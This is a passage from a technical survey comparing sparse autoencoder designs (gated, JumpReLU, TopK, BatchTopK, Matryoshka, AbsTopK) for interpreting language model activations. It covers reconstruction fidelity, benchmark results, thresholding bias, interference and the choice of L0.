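At the same L0, gated autoencoders reconstruct activations better than plain L1 ones at nearly every site where Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two. The L1 penalty makes a plain autoencoder's magnitudes too small, and gating corrects them, but this correction accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

### Correcting only the magnitudes

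Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L. They trained plain autoencoders, froze them, and then learned two more numbers for each latent, a scale and a shift. With $z_i$ as the frozen encoder's score, the new output is

$$f_i(x) = \mathbb{1}[z_i > 0]\;\text{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i} z_i + c_i\big) .$$

This has the same form as a tied gated encoder, with the frozen plain encoder as the gate. In the earlier toy example, a ReLU latent with a threshold of 1 outputs 1 when the projection is 2. A shift of 1 corrects the output for this projection and every other projection above the threshold.

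The scale and shift removed the shrinkage but improved the reconstructions only a little, leaving most of the gap to a gated autoencoder with the same number of latents. The corrected autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder directions as the plain one, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gating helps mainly by producing better directions.

However, the corrected autoencoder also keeps its old firing thresholds, so some of the remaining gap could come from better thresholds instead of better directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that plain autoencoders tend to have many weak firings, which increase L0 but add little to the reconstruction. They suggest that switching these off after training, which takes little compute, might close part of the gap, but they don't measure how much. Each feature would then fire only when its magnitude exceeded a positive threshold, which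 would turn the plain encoder into a JumpReLU encoder.

### Replacing the encoder with a search

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also compared the decoder directions on their own. They discarded each trained encoder and used a search algorithm to find a sparse combination of the decoder's directions for each input. The algorithm looks for magnitudes α that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero } \alpha_i, \text{ all } \alpha_i \geq 0 .$$

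Finding the exact solution is impractical with hundreds of thousands of directions, so they used an approximate method called gradient pursuit. It repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the remaining reconstruction error, then adjusts the magnitudes of all the directions picked so far.

A search can avoid mistakes that a one-step encoder makes. In the earlier example with $x = 3d_1 + d_3$, TopK with k = 2 kept $d_2$, which overlaps with $d_1$, instead of $d_3$. A search picks $d_1$ first and subtracts $3d_1$ from $x$, which leaves $d_3$. Because $d_3$ has a dot product of 0 with $d_2$, the search picks $d_3$ next and reconstructs $x$ perfectly.

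At most values of k, the gated dictionaries recovered slightly more of the language model's loss than the plain ones, but the best plain dictionary was about as good as the best gated one. The best plain dictionary came from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, and the best gated dictionary came from one with an L0 of about 20. Even when the search could use only 10 directions, dictionaries from autoencoders with an L0 near 100 beat those from autoencoders with an L0 near 10.

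This suggests that a plain autoencoder can learn good decoder directions if the L1 penalty is weak, but its encoder then activates about 100 latents per input. A gated autoencoder can learn comparable directions with a much sparser code. Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that the difference in L0 may be partly an artifact, because weak activations inflate the L0 of plain autoencoders.

The search also showed how far each encoder falls short of the best reconstruction its decoder allows. This gap was much smaller for the gated autoencoder, and errors in the plain autoencoder's scale and shift didn't account for the difference. So part of the improvement comes from the gated encoder choosing better latents or using better encoder directions.

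A search is an imperfect way to judge dictionaries, because a dictionary that reconstructs well under a search is not necessarily closer to the features the model uses. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders that replace the encoder with matching pursuit, a simpler relative of gradient pursuit. On synthetic data with known features, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features, because the search exploited the overlap between feature directions.

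### The size of the improvement

Rajamanoharan and colleagues list runs for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, including a plain and a gated autoencoder with almost the same L0. The last column of the table shows a sparser gated autoencoder that matches the plain one's fidelity.

| | Plain | Gated | Sparser gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 27.8 | 28.0 | 12.3 |
| Latents | 196,608 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
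| Latents alive | 88% | 99% | 97% |
| Loss recovered | 97.15% | 98.53% | 97.14% |
| Language model's loss | 3.03 | 2.79 | 3.03 |
| Increase over the normal loss of 2.54 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The difference in loss recovered is only 1.4 percentage points because zeroing this layer raises the loss to 19.6, which makes the denominator large. Gating cuts the loss added by the reconstruction roughly in half. The gated autoencoder also needs fewer than half as many active latents to reach the same fidelity.

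The difference is too large to be noise between runs. Two other gated runs with the same λ recovered 98.58% and 98.62%, and none of the 11 plain runs at this site recovered more than 97.95%. The plain autoencoder also has more live latents, because the comparison matches training compute rather than width.

A rough calculation shows why fixing the shrinkage improves reconstruction so little here. The plain autoencoder has a γ of 0.88, so the best single correction enlarges its reconstructions by 14%. This lowers the squared error by about 2% of the reconstructions' average squared length, since $(1/0.88 - 1)^2 \approx 0.02$. Correcting each latent separately could reduce the error further, since weak latents lose a larger share of their magnitude. But when Wright and Sharkey corrected each latent's scale on Pythia-70M, the squared error fell by only 6%.

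Gated autoencoders had the better trade-off at every site tested on Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP sites on Gemma-7B. Loss recovered can be unreliable, as it was for the attention outputs at Gemma-7B's layer 27. A plain autoencoder with an average L0 of 0.0 scored 121% there because it lowered the language model's loss from 2.54 to 2.43. The text in the experiment differed from Gemma's training data, and on this text the model did better when a constant replaced those activations.

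### Comparisons between the newer rules in 2024

For their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. The comparison covered the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. At the same L0, JumpReLU autoencoders raised the language model's loss less than gated ones did. They did at least as well as TopK autoencoders and often slightly better.

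Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over the other methods, partly because it takes less compute to train. It doesn't need the auxiliary reconstruction that gating uses or the partial sort of the scores that TopK uses. They tested only one model thoroughly, though preliminary runs on the Pythia models gave very similar results.

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They set k to 16, 32 or 64 and tuned JumpReLU's penalty to give about the same L0. BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU in every case. It also increased the language model's loss less than JumpReLU did at every k on GPT-2 Small, but only at k = 16 on Gemma 2 2B.

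On Gemma 2 2B at k = 32 and 64, the autoencoder with the larger squared error harmed the language model's predictions less. Bussmann and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that BatchTopK gives more latents to inputs with large activations, which lowers the squared error but may help the predictions less.

The ranking may also depend on training length. Bussmann and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion. JumpReLU thresholds move slowly, so a short run could put JumpReLU at a disadvantage. No one has tested this directly, and the 8-billion-token comparison didn't include BatchTopK.

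### Very frequent latents

Some latents fire on over 10% of tokens, whatever the text is about. These were more common in JumpReLU autoencoders than in gated ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU autoencoders had about as many of them as TopK autoencoders, or fewer.

No autoencoder had more than 78 latents that each fired on over 10% of tokens, but 78 such latents would add at least about 8 to the average L0, a noticeable part of a sparse code. These latents also tended to be harder to interpret than others, although they were easier to interpret in sparser autoencoders.

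At a lower cut-off of 1% of tokens, however, gated autoencoders had about as many frequently firing latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more when L0 was high. Gating therefore seems to spread frequent firing over more latents rather than eliminate it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated autoencoders may already be close to the best possible trade-off without latents that activate very often. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage in fidelity comes from latents that people find hard to use, and penalising those latents would reduce that advantage.

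### Interpretability ratings

In the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked people to judge whether latents had a clear meaning, without telling them which type of autoencoder each latent came from. The raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than plain ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Gated latents may be slightly easier to interpret, but the result is also consistent with no difference.

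The JumpReLU paper repeated the exercise with 81 autoencoders, three for each combination of rule, layer and site. Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder, giving 405 ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found similar distributions of ratings for gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents. But with 135 ratings per rule, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

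In another test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, based on examples, then used each description to predict how strongly the latent fired on each token. The correlation between predicted and actual magnitudes was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated latents, but it varied much more within each type. A JumpReLU encoder with random weights scored much lower, though clearly above zero. The test checked the descriptions on the same examples used to write them, so it doesn't show how well they apply to new text.

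### Rankings on practical tasks

Most comparisons in 2024 used fidelity at a given L0 as the main score. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) added tests that more closely measure what people want from the latents. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

Five of the types were ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. Another, p-annealing, changes the sparsity penalty gradually during training. The seventh, Matryoshka, uses BatchTopK to select latents but has a different reconstruction loss:

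$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, and the sum runs over a few values of m up to the full number. A dictionary of 16,000 latents might, for example, also have to reconstruct the input with only its first 1,000 or its first 4,000. The early latents must therefore do a reasonable job on their own, which encourages them to represent general properties.

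At an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst fidelity was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly equal. Karvonen and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, even fewer than Bussmann and colleagues used, so short training may again partly explain JumpReLU's third place.

The other tests gave a different order. The table shows the results for the largest autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B.

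| Test | What a good score requires | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A latent for a general property also fires when a more specific latent applies | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| Attribute editing (RAVEL) | Editing latents can change the country of Paris without changing its language | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| Spurious correlation removal | Switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Matryoshka | ReLU |
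| Targeted probe perturbation | Switching off the latents for one class affects only that class's classifier | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| Probing with one latent, L0 of 40 to 200 | A single latent predicts a labelled property, such as sentiment | Matryoshka | little difference between types |

All six alternatives to the plain ReLU autoencoder reconstructed more accurately than it did and beat it on the first four tests. Among these newer types, though, reconstruction accuracy was a poor predictor of test results. Matryoshka ranked fifth on reconstruction but did best on all five tests in the table. The P-annealing autoencoder showed less absorption than the gated one, although its reconstructions were worse.

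Matryoshka succeeds because its loss changes which features the latents learn. It selects latents in the same way as BatchTopK, so its success doesn't come from a better way of separating detection from magnitude. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on Gemma 2 2B in which Matryoshka training lowered an absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but also reduced the variance explained by two percentage points.

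Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other types. Its advantage in removing spurious correlations appeared on Gemma 2 2B but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to Pythia representing the test's concepts less well. Shi and colleagues also mention experiments on models that play board games, where the true features are known. Matryoshka did no better than the others in those experiments.

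ReLU also ranks low on fidelity in results from 2026. In one set of runs from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), TopK recovered 95.4% of the language model's loss with an L0 of 40. ReLU recovered 90.2% with an L0 of 44, and only 94.5% even with an L0 of 122.

Whether BatchTopK or JumpReLU performs better depends on the setting. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the two as nearly equivalent and both as state of the art. JumpReLU was clearly ahead at high L0 in the earlier test with 16 latents per property, but it was trained with Anthropic's recipe, so that result may not apply to the original JumpReLU method.

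### Better reconstruction without better results

A larger dictionary almost always improves reconstruction. In *SAEBench*, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally increased loss recovered and automated interpretability scores. But absorption became worse for every type of autoencoder, if only slightly for Matryoshka. Most types also became worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary splits general concepts into many narrow latents, so switching off a few no longer removes the whole concept.

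The plain ReLU autoencoder had the worst fidelity but the best overall score at probing with a single latent. It reached that score with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, which is far less sparse than most people would choose. Scores on this test fall within a narrow range, so this result deserves less weight than the large differences in absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that many *SAEBench* scores vary substantially between training runs.

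Synthetic data avoids some of this noise because the true features are known. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, of which 34 were present on average. Some features were more specific versions of others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers then trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each value.

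Despite their poor reconstructions, Matryoshka autoencoders again matched the true features best, both in the directions they learned and in when their latents fired. They lost this advantage at low L0, apparently because many of their latents died. No type of autoencoder recovered the features perfectly, even though the data consisted of sums of directions, as sparse autoencoders assume.

The downstream tests have weaknesses too. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A small difference between two rules on such a test is therefore weak evidence of which one found better features.

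Two papers from October 2026 raise similar doubts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* re-evaluated 252 *SAEBench* autoencoders and reports that earlier scores had missed redundant latents and latents with several meanings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* examined ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on three language models. It concludes that autoencoders can behave well without learning reproducible features.

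Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler baseline methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled activations often recognises a known property better than one that uses an autoencoder's latents. The latents did beat a weaker baseline, a classifier limited to the same small number of individual residual-stream coordinates.

### What large releases use

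Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2. Google DeepMind (2024) says it was hard to balance detecting features against estimating their strength with the original design, and that JumpReLU made this easier.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, also uses JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues chose it because it had a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than the alternatives, and because its training method can directly penalise latents that fire too often. The straight-through estimator makes this penalty possible because a latent's frequency is the average of its on/off value over a batch. With a strong enough penalty, they eliminated all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which had been more of a problem for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders.

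The team also trained these autoencoders with a Matryoshka loss, which, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, helps them detect more useful concepts and fixes flaws. The collection therefore combines JumpReLU's learned thresholds with the loss that did best in *SAEBench*.

McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage to the training of a few autoencoders, which also compares the language model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. Training for the model's behaviour can matter as much as the choice of encoder. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which such training made the language model's loss increase less than 45% as much as it did with an ordinary autoencoder at the same L0. However, when the predictions were the only target, different runs learned different latents.

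In the main Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, more latents and a higher L0 improved fidelity but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. McDougall and colleagues say they are now less excited about fundamental research into new architectures and more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and practical tasks such as debugging strange model behaviour.

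## Errors in magnitude and detection that remain

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders have almost no systematic shrinkage, but their individual magnitudes are still inexact, as Bal's refitting test showed for TopK. Some of the remaining errors are in magnitude, some are in detection, and others come from the linear score that both depend on.

### Selection bias

A threshold tends to block readings that noise has pushed down, so the readings that pass are too high on average. Suppose the true amount of a feature is 1, the latent's score measures it with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the latent fires only when the score is above 1. Half of the readings pass, and they average 1.4, because the mean of the upper half of a normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations above the centre. The other half become 0, so the average over all readings is 0.7, a bias of −0.3.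 *Beyond Thresholding* (2008) gives an exact formula for this overall bias.

In the next table, the noise and threshold stay the same and the true amount varies. Hard thresholding leaves readings above the threshold unchanged, as JumpReLU does, while soft thresholding subtracts 1 from them. The squared errors include the cases where the latent stays off.

| True amount | Fires | Average when firing, hard | Average when firing, soft | Squared error, hard | Squared error, soft |
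|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.03 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Soft thresholding is better for absent and weak features, because noise that gets through becomes a small output instead of a large one, but it is much worse for strong features. This is a tradeoff between bias and variance. *Wavelet methods in statistics* (2007) explains that, at the same threshold, hard thresholding gives estimates with more variance, while soft thresholding shifts even the largest coefficients by the full threshold.

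Neither soft nor hard thresholding is better in general. *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) finds that soft thresholding has a lower worst-case error than hard thresholding for signals with few nonzero entries. *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values* (2014) finds that soft thresholding has twice the worst-case error of hard thresholding when applied to the singular values of a noisy matrix.

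Firm thresholding is a compromise that uses two cut-offs. It sets readings below the lower one to zero and leaves readings above the upper one unchanged, and its output rises linearly between the two. With cut-offs of 1 and 2, readings of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 become 0.4, 1 and 2. In the 2011 comparison, it had a lower worst-case error than either of the other rules. JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK do not have this gradual rise.

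Detection causes a magnitude error called selection bias, because the same noise affects both selection and measurement. Weak instances of a feature tend to pass when noise raises their readings, so the latent overstates them. Training can remove the bias on average by lowering the latent's slope or offset until its errors cancel over all its firings. But the latent can't distinguish readings raised by noise from the rest, so it still overstates the weak instances that pass, and the errors cancel only because it understates strong ones. A gate that read the feature with independent noise would avoid the bias, but tied gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders use the same projection for both selection and measurement.

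### Weak activations reported as absent

A feature with a true amount of 0.5 passes the threshold in the table only 16% of the time. The misses are detection errors, and the magnitude formula can't correct them because the output is zero whatever the formula gives. With an L0 penalty of 1 per firing latent, a miss can even lower the training loss, since leaving out an amount of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the squared error but removes 1 from the penalty.

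One defence is that most weak activations are noise. This can be checked on synthetic data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features vary more in strength in *SynthSAEBench*, the learned directions matched the true features better, but every type of autoencoder became worse at detecting when a feature was present, because weak instances were hard to tell from interference. Allowing more latents to fire caught more true instances but also produced more false firings.

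The best autoencoders in that study reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression, which also uses one hyperplane per feature but was trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So on this data, most of the missed detections come from badly placed hyperplanes rather than from the use of hyperplanes.

Missed firings are easy to overlook because people usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives the example of a latent for harmful requests. The texts that activate it may all be harmful requests, but they don't show how many harmful requests fail to activate it. For someone using the latent as a monitor, that number matters more than the share of activating texts that are harmful.

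### Interference in the score

Each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so every active direction that isn't perpendicular to the encoder direction contributes to it. One example is the score of latent 1 when the directions are three unit vectors in the plane, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$.

| Input | True amount of $d_1$ | Score with $w_1 = (1, 0)$ | Score with $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ |
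|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2d_2$ | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| $2d_3$ | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

With the first encoder direction, latent 1 scores higher when its feature is absent than when it is present. Tilting the encoder direction away from $d_2$ removes the interference from $d_2$ but doubles the interference from $d_3$. For every encoder direction that reads $d_1$ correctly, the scores for $d_2$ and $d_3$ add up to 2.4, so at least one is 1.2 or more. No threshold can therefore accept $d_1$ and reject the other two.

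A ranking rule can do better at detection because it compares scores. If each latent reads along its own direction, TopK with K = 1 picks the right latent for all three inputs. Its magnitudes can still be wrong. For $d_1 + d_2$, TopK with K = 2 selects the right two latents but gives each a magnitude of 1.6 instead of 1. Interference thus comes from the shared linear score and causes errors in both detection and magnitude.

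In a large space, each overlap between feature directions is smaller, but there are more overlaps. In the *SynthSAEBench* data, the typical dot product between two directions is about 0.035, and about 34 features with strengths of roughly 4 to 5 are present at once. A latent that reads along its own feature's direction would pick up interference with a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is well below a feature strength of 4 but close to a strength of 1.

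The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by replacing a search with a learned encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only when the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity can't do this. They assume N possible features, at most K of them present, and activations with M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough for a search to recover the features. The encoder computes N scores from M numbers, so the scores can vary in at most M independent ways, which is too few to match every possible sparse code.

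The proof doesn't give the size of the gap, so O'Neill and colleagues also ran experiments. They first trained the encoders on the true codes, using data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features present in each input. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached a correlation with the true codes about 0.1 higher than a standard encoder did. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding, which runs a new search for each input, did over 10% better than the other methods.

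On GPT-2 the difference in fidelity was small. The encoder with a hidden layer had a normalised error of 0.055 at an L0 of 31, and the ReLU autoencoder had 0.061 at an L0 of 36. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test TopK or JumpReLU encoders, so the gap between an encoder with a hidden layer and one that separates detection from magnitude is unknown.

A better search for each input's code may not be enough on its own. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), sparse autoencoders levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with the true codes, on problems where a separate search for each input recovered them almost perfectly. Replacing the encoder with that search while keeping the autoencoder's dictionary did not close the gap, so the dictionary must have been wrong. This fits the earlier finding on GELU-1L that both directions and encoders contribute to reconstruction error.

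Sometimes no encoder can determine from an activation which features produced it. In the plane example, $d_2 + d_3$ equals $1.2\,d_1$ exactly, so the same activation could come from $d_1$ alone or from $d_2$ and $d_3$ together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, a second encoder can always match the first one's accuracy while firing different latents on some inputs. With such a dictionary, training runs could agree perfectly on the directions and still differ in their on/off codes.

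Defenders of simple encoders reply that a more powerful search is the wrong tool, because the model can't run such a search on its own activations either. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong". They point out that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, whereas a sparse autoencoder closely resembles one of the model's own MLP layers and should have similar power to separate features.

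O'Neill and colleagues find the standard encoder too restrictive, since a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. They found that an encoder with a hidden layer had more interpretable latents. A language model's descriptions of these latents predicted their firing with a median F1 of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the standard encoder. The model based each description on the latent's ten strongest activations, so these scores provide little evidence about weak or borderline firings.

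*SynthSAEBench* gives the defenders some support on different grounds. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the autoencoders that use matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the true features less well. Those autoencoders had only one latent for every four features, so the search could use overlaps between features to reconstruct the ones that had no latent. The small experiments in which searching did better had enough latents, but real dictionaries probably have too few, which is a reason for caution about stronger encoders.

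Interference may affect the model as much as it affects the encoder. This would excuse the encoder's errors in detection better than its errors in magnitude, because the decoder multiplies a false score of 1.2 by $d_1$ and adds the result to a reconstruction that other latents may already have completed.

### Inputs near a boundary

When a latent's score is close to the firing boundary, a small change in the input can turn the latent on or off. This is a detection error, and in gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders it also makes the output jump.

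*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, which added random noise to the scores, directly measures such flips. Its GELU-1L autoencoders had 2,048 latents and a target L0 of 256. The experiment ran each token through the encoder twice with independent noise, then divided the number of latents that fired both times by the number that fired at least once. This overlap is 1 if the noise doesn't change which latents fire, and about 0.067 if both sets of latents are chosen at random.

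| Noise (standard deviation) | TopK overlap | BatchTopK overlap | JumpReLU overlap | JumpReLU L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.263 | 122 |
| 0.223 | 0.109 | 0.097 | 0.553 | 331 |
| 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.719 | 268 |
| 0.082 | 0.262 | 0.188 | 0.722 | 269 |
| 0.050 | 0.292 | 0.210 | 0.709 | 270 |

At the lowest noise level, the two passes of the TopK encoder shared about 116 of their 256 latents (an overlap of 0.292), while those of the JumpReLU encoder shared about 224 of 270. In an ordinary TopK autoencoder, trained without noise, the median gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected score was only 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than even the lowest noise level.

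Normal autoencoders don't add noise to their scores, so these numbers overstate their fragility. The noise was also present throughout training, and even the lowest level of noise reduced the variance explained from 90% to 75% for TopK and from 92% to 78% for JumpReLU. JumpReLU's overlap may be partly due to latents that fire on most tokens and would coincide anyway. Steadier selection didn't accompany better reconstruction. Among the JumpReLU runs with similar L0, the overlap stayed near 0.71 while the variance explained rose from 68% to 78%.

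Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used a more natural disturbance, paraphrasing texts to see whether the active latents of TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 stayed on. Paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the active latents with scores nearest the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the share of rare latents that stayed on after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Dictionary size made little difference.

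Some of these flips may be correct, since a latent can track a particular word that the paraphrase removed. But Huang and colleagues reduced the flips by training the autoencoder to keep a text's active latents ranked above the latents closest to displacing them on the paraphrase. The share of rare latents that stayed active rose by 8.8 percentage points and reconstruction changed little, so at least part of the instability was avoidable.

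Integrated gradients leaves jumps out of its attributions, as the gated encoder showed, so it loses completeness, the guarantee that attributions add up to the whole change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, lists completeness among its properties. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines the method for continuous functions and derives completeness from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which doesn't hold across a jump. The problem arises only when the path runs through the encoder, because varying the latent's output directly never crosses the jump.

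### The wrong number of active latents

Every rule needs a target L0, or a penalty that leads to one. If L0 is too low, the autoencoder learns the wrong directions. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and only one latent may fire. When the first feature is present, it has strength 1, and half the time the second is present too, also with strength 1. A latent that writes exactly along $d_1$ leaves an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting its direction 32° towards $d_2$ lowers the error to 0.19, so a latent that mixes the two features has a lower loss.

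Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the same effect in *Sparse but Wrong*. Their smallest experiment used five features in perpendicular directions, with two present on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they absorbed a negative amount of it.

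In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they compared a trained autoencoder with one built from the true directions, both limited to an L0 of 5. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct one had 4.88, so anyone choosing between them by the usual trade-off curve would have rejected the correct dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it. Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but in their experiment it left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 corrupted every latent.

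This error is in the dictionary directions, which are wrong before detection or magnitude estimation begins. Refitting the magnitudes doesn't help, because even the best magnitude for a direction that mixes two features still adds both. Learning a threshold for each latent doesn't help either if the sparsity penalty forces L0 too low, although JumpReLU tended to settle near the true L0 on this toy data.

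Nobody knows the true L0 for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions as a guide, since mixing features makes latents resemble each other. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers using a few latents also performed best near 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, because its minimum can be broad.

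Raising L0 also has a drawback if Huang and colleagues are right that a larger k puts more rare latents close to the cut-off. The two results come from different models and tests, so they don't identify a single best L0, but they suggest that no L0 removes both errors.

### Negative scores

ReLU, ordinary gated, JumpReLU and TopK encoders set negative scores to zero, so a feature with two opposite ends, such as male and female, needs two latents. If one of the latents is missing, the encoder fails to detect that end of the feature.

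Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and their signs. With k = 2 and scores of 5, −4, 3 and 1, TopK keeps 5 and 3, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. If the directions are perpendicular and the scores are the true amounts, the squared error is 17 with TopK and 10 with AbsTopK. Zhu and colleagues show one trained latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

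In tests against TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels and did best across seven probing and steering tasks. The models were also steered towards refusing harmful requests. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK.

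A simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations of two labelled groups of examples, beat AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of four settings, by at most one point. AbsTopK preserved at least as much MMLU performance in all four.

Two problems weaken part of this evidence. In the reconstruction comparison, Zhu and colleagues set the JumpReLU thresholds by hand, which gives up that design's main advantage. They also name spurious correlation removal as a task where AbsTopK gained most, but that test now looks unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited it on synthetic data with 35 trained autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true features. According to *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, the test ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones, and the audit advises against using either this test or targeted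 probe perturbation. Matryoshka's lead on those two tests in *SAEBench* deserves less weight for the same reason.

Nelson and colleagues adopted AbsTopK on the theoretical grounds that a dictionary containing both a direction and its near-opposite wastes capacity and violates the conditions under which sparse codes are unique. They add that AbsTopK reduces reconstruction error without extra parameters. Their full design reconstructed better than a standard TopK autoencoder and was more stable between training runs, but it includes other changes, so these results don't isolate the effect of keeping negative scores.

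A large negative score also doesn't always mean that the opposite of a feature is present. In the earlier example of three directions at 120°, the input $d_1 + d_2$ gives the third latent a score of −1, the largest in absolute value. AbsTopK with k = 1 would keep only that latent. Since $-d_3$ equals $d_1 + d_2$, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the on/off code would mark only the third feature as present when the input contains only the first two.
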